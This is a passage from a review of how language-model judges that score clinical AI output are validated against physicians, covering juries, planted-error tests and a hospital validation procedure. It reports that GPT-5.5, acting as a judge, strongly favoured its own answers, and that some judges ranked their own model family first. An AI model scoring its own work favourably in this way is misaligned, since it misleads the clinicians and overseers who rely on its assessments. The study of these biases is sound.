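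The judges mostly agreed with the specialists that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the other systems. Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking and the specialists' ranking, averaged over the five criteria, was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. It was −0.067 when the judges formed a jury.

These figures are less alarming than they look because they come from rankings of only four systems. Four systems make six pairs, so five criteria give 30 pairs to order. Assuming there were no ties, Gemini put 22 pairs in the same order as the specialists, Claude 19, the jury 14 and GPT-5.5 12. Random ordering would average 15. Some of the specialists' own orderings are also close to chance. On accuracy, their scores for Claude and Gemini were −1.5% and −2.1%, each with an uncertainty of about 8 points either way. The specialists also agreed only weakly with each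 other, with weighted kappas from 0.09 to 0.38.

GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy, while the specialists ranked them last on all five criteria. This result is harder to dismiss because a preference for longer answers doesn't explain it. GPT-5.5's answers were usually the shorter ones.

Feng and colleagues also describe the judges as overconfident, because they produced more lopsided results than the specialists. The prompt's instruction to reserve ties for "genuinely indistinguishable answers" may have caused some of this. OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians. Only 1.2% of those it contacted completed the survey. The researchers had no affiliation with the company and have released the questions, answers and ratings.

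#### The same judge on five tasks

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) later tested whether a judge that does well on one clinical task also does well on others. They gathered physicians' scores from seven earlier studies and had eight models score the same answers. The table shows the share of answers on which a judge's score was within one point of the physicians' score on a five-point scale or, for the middle three tasks, within 10% of the maximum.

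| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Trained Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Management decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Emergency department diagnoses | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

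Claude was the best of the three commercial judges on three tasks and the worst on the other two. On the 19-point rubric, Claude and GPT-5 were mostly too harsh rather than erratic. Their average scores were 57% and 59%, against the physicians' 74%, but their kappas were still 0.48 and 0.54. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published cases but more lenient than the physicians on the emergency ones, so a hospital can't correct its scores by adding a fixed number of points. None of the three systematically favored its own answers, unlike GPT-5.5 in the specialist study.

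The last column shows results for an open model that the researchers trained separately for each scoring rubric, using answers from 2 to 46 cases. For the 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised its agreement from 46% to 61%. Changing the prompt worked less well. Adding five scored examples lowered the untrained model's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and automatic prompt optimisation lowered it on management decisions from 72% to 63%. In the German audit, though, examples had helped most judges.

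A trained judge of this kind copies its physicians' standard, including any flaws in the rubric. Buckley and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the management questions after seeing only about the first 40 words of each case, and it still earned at least 80% of the points on four out of five cases. The judge may have scored those answers as the physicians would have, but if a model can score that high without seeing most of the case, the rubric can't be measuring how well it uses the case.

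### When a jury helps

A jury can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. A jury can also be less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time, the other two are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 79% of the time.

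Supporters of juries often cite a result from MedHELM, a large benchmark of medical tasks. According to Li, Akhtar and colleagues, its jury had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. This suggests that the jury was about as good as another clinician, in tasks where clinicians didn't agree much. The result doesn't show that the jury was better than a single judge.

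*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a jury of ten models to decide whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. The jury's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Each model judging alone had a substantially lower kappa than the jury. Whether a fact appears is a yes-or-no question with little room for taste, so one model's mistakes are probably lapses that the others don't share.

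Juries have done worse in other studies. The jury in the German audit brought no measurable gain, which Pakull and colleagues provisionally attribute to outliers among its members. In MedQADE, the best jury's kappa was only 0.001 higher than that of Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though the researchers tried many combinations of judges and picked the best on the same questions they used for scoring. The jury in the Rwandan study matched clinicians on just one more criterion than the best single judge. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, averaging three commercial judges gave 44% agreement on the 19-point rubric, compared with 68% for Gemini alone, because Claude and GPT-5 were both too harsh.

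A jury therefore seems most useful for checking facts, and least useful when its members share a bias or one of them is much better than the others. Finding out whether a jury would help takes a hospital little extra work, because it only has to combine verdicts it already collected while testing each judge.

### Planting known errors

Clinicians' ratings are the expensive part of all these tests. A team can avoid needing most of these ratings by damaging texts on purpose and checking whether the judge's scores fall.

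*EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) describes free software from NHS England that automates this testing. In the paper's experiment, a language model wrote a note from each of 120 conversations between doctors and patients, with instructions either to rephrase it without changing the meaning, to make minor changes to the content, or to change the meaning significantly. A good judge should score the rephrased notes highest and the significantly altered ones lowest.

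| Evaluator | Average correlation with the correct order |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, detailed prompt | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B, brief prompt | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, detailed prompt | 0.995 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, brief prompt | 0.992 |
| Qwen3 14B, brief prompt | 0.967 |
| Qwen3 14B, detailed prompt | 0.924 |
| BERTScore | 0.431 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.323 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.049 |

The test easily separates language models from word-overlap scores. It is much less useful for choosing among judges, since even an 8-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect. Telling a rephrased note from one with a significantly different meaning is easy, but a model of the same size did badly when Croxford and colleagues used it to score summaries with PDSQI-9.

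A judge can pass a planted-error test and still be biased. When the judges scored ordinary notes by six models, the Gemma judge ranked a Gemma model first, and the Qwen judge, which is Qwen3 14B, ranked its own notes first. The Gemma models may have written the best notes, since a Llama judge with the brief prompt also ranked them highest. A planted-error test can't settle whether the judges were biased, because it compares notes by how much someone has altered them, not by who wrote them.

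A hospital can make the test harder by planting the errors it fears in the notes. It could delete a penicillin allergy, multiply a dose by ten, or reverse "no evidence of pulmonary embolism", making one change per note. It should then report the share caught for each kind of error, because a judge may catch wrong doses but miss deleted allergies. The test should also include harmless rewordings, to measure false alarms. A clinician should check a sample of the planted errors, since changes that software makes to a note can be harmless or even true.

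### A validation procedure

The results above suggest a sequence of tests a hospital could run on a judge before relying on it. Suppose the hospital wants to screen for serious errors in discharge summaries written by a language model.

A test of a judge against clinicians should begin with the intended use, because the use determines which mistakes matter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries a week, 50 of them contain a serious error, and the judge performs as well as the best one did on the German letters. It would flag about 350 summaries for clinicians to read, including 45 of the 50 faulty ones. The other five faulty summaries would go out unread. This would be better than no checking, but worse than having careful clinicians read every summary. Before seeing any results, the hospital should decide how many missed errors it can accept, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the judge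 achieves.

Testing a judge requires summaries that clinicians have rated. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored texts, each rated by at least two physicians. The texts should include bad ones as well as good ones. If the physicians rate too few of the same texts, it's hard to tell how well they agree with each other. In *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain discharge instructions, two physicians had only 20 cases in common. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between their ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.49, so the correlation couldn't serve as a benchmark for the judge.

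A judge has to be compared with physicians separately on each criterion. Bulla and colleagues would have learned little about their jury's performance on completeness from its good results on accuracy. The judge in *AI Consilium* had an average error of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, but its error for the quality of the final conclusion was 1.67. A judge that always answered 1.5 could never be off by more than 1.5, although the 1.67 includes some penalties that a plain average would not.

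For each criterion, the hospital should also check whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) reports that its judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with at least one of two medically trained annotators 86.2% of the time. Yet the judge rated 69.3% of the conversations "Strong", while the annotators gave that rating to 47.7% in their settled verdicts. Someone who trusted the judge's ratings because of the high agreement rate would have greatly overestimated the chatbots' performance.

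#### Counting missed errors

For a safety check, the missed-error rate matters more than any of these comparisons, and it takes the most texts to measure. Even with 88 faulty sections, the German audit could only place the miss rate between 5% and 18%. If a judge misses none of 59 faulty summaries, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%, because

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 50 in every 1,000 summaries are faulty, clinicians would have to read nearly 1,200 to find 59 faulty ones. The hospital can add summaries with planted errors to reach that number, but it should report the results for those separately, since natural errors may be subtler. It should measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary summaries, in their usual proportions.

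#### Stability and consequences

If the judge compares pairs, the hospital should run every pair in both orders and treat a flipped verdict as a tie. A judge that flips on a third of the pairs, as MedGemma did, isn't worth using for this purpose. The hospital should run pointwise and pass-or-fail judges repeatedly on the same texts. The German pass-or-fail judges' verdicts differed between runs on an average of 6.5% to 10.3% of sections, depending on the model, so some faulty sections would pass on one run and fail on the next.

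The substitution test comes after these checks because it shows which decisions the judge's errors would change. For screening, the hospital can list the summaries that the judge would have released but the clinicians would have stopped. A senior clinician should then read them, because nine missed typing errors and nine missed drug interactions give the same miss rate. For choosing between two products, the hospital can check whether the judge's scores and the clinicians' scores lead to the same purchase.

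#### Testing again after a change

A validation result applies only to the model, prompt and type of text that the hospital tested. In the German audit, changing the prompt could raise or lower a judge's results by more than ten points, and in the study by Buckley and colleagues it lowered agreement by nine points on two of the tasks. So the hospital should keep a fixed set of rated summaries and rerun the judge on them whenever it changes the judge's model, prompt or reference material. A new version of the software that writes the summaries may make different mistakes, so the hospital should collect new ratings for its output.

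A judge's model can change without anyone at the hospital changing it, because companies offer models under names such as "latest", which can start to refer to a new model at any time. The MedQADE researchers requested Gemini 3 Flash under such a name and recorded which version answered. A hospital should request a fixed version where possible. None of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed stable over time, and Genovese and colleagues found that most research on judges includes no testing in live clinical work. After launch, clinicians should keep reading a random sample of the summaries that the judge passes, since nothing else will reveal errors that the first test didn't include.

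Pakull and colleagues suggest storing every verdict in the hospital's record system along with the model, prompt, random seed and time, so that staff could trace a bad summary to the exact judge that passed it. Pakull and colleagues also followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline on what studies of language models should report. Buckley and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's version, prompt, calibration data and agreement with physicians, alongside the physicians' agreement with each other.

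Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite two sources of rules for medical AI in general: US Food and Drug Administration guidance on continuing evaluation of AI that changes after approval, and the European Union's AI Act, which they say requires transparency and human oversight. How far these rules apply to a judge probably depends on how it is used, so a hospital should get legal advice before letting a judge decide which summaries go out unread.
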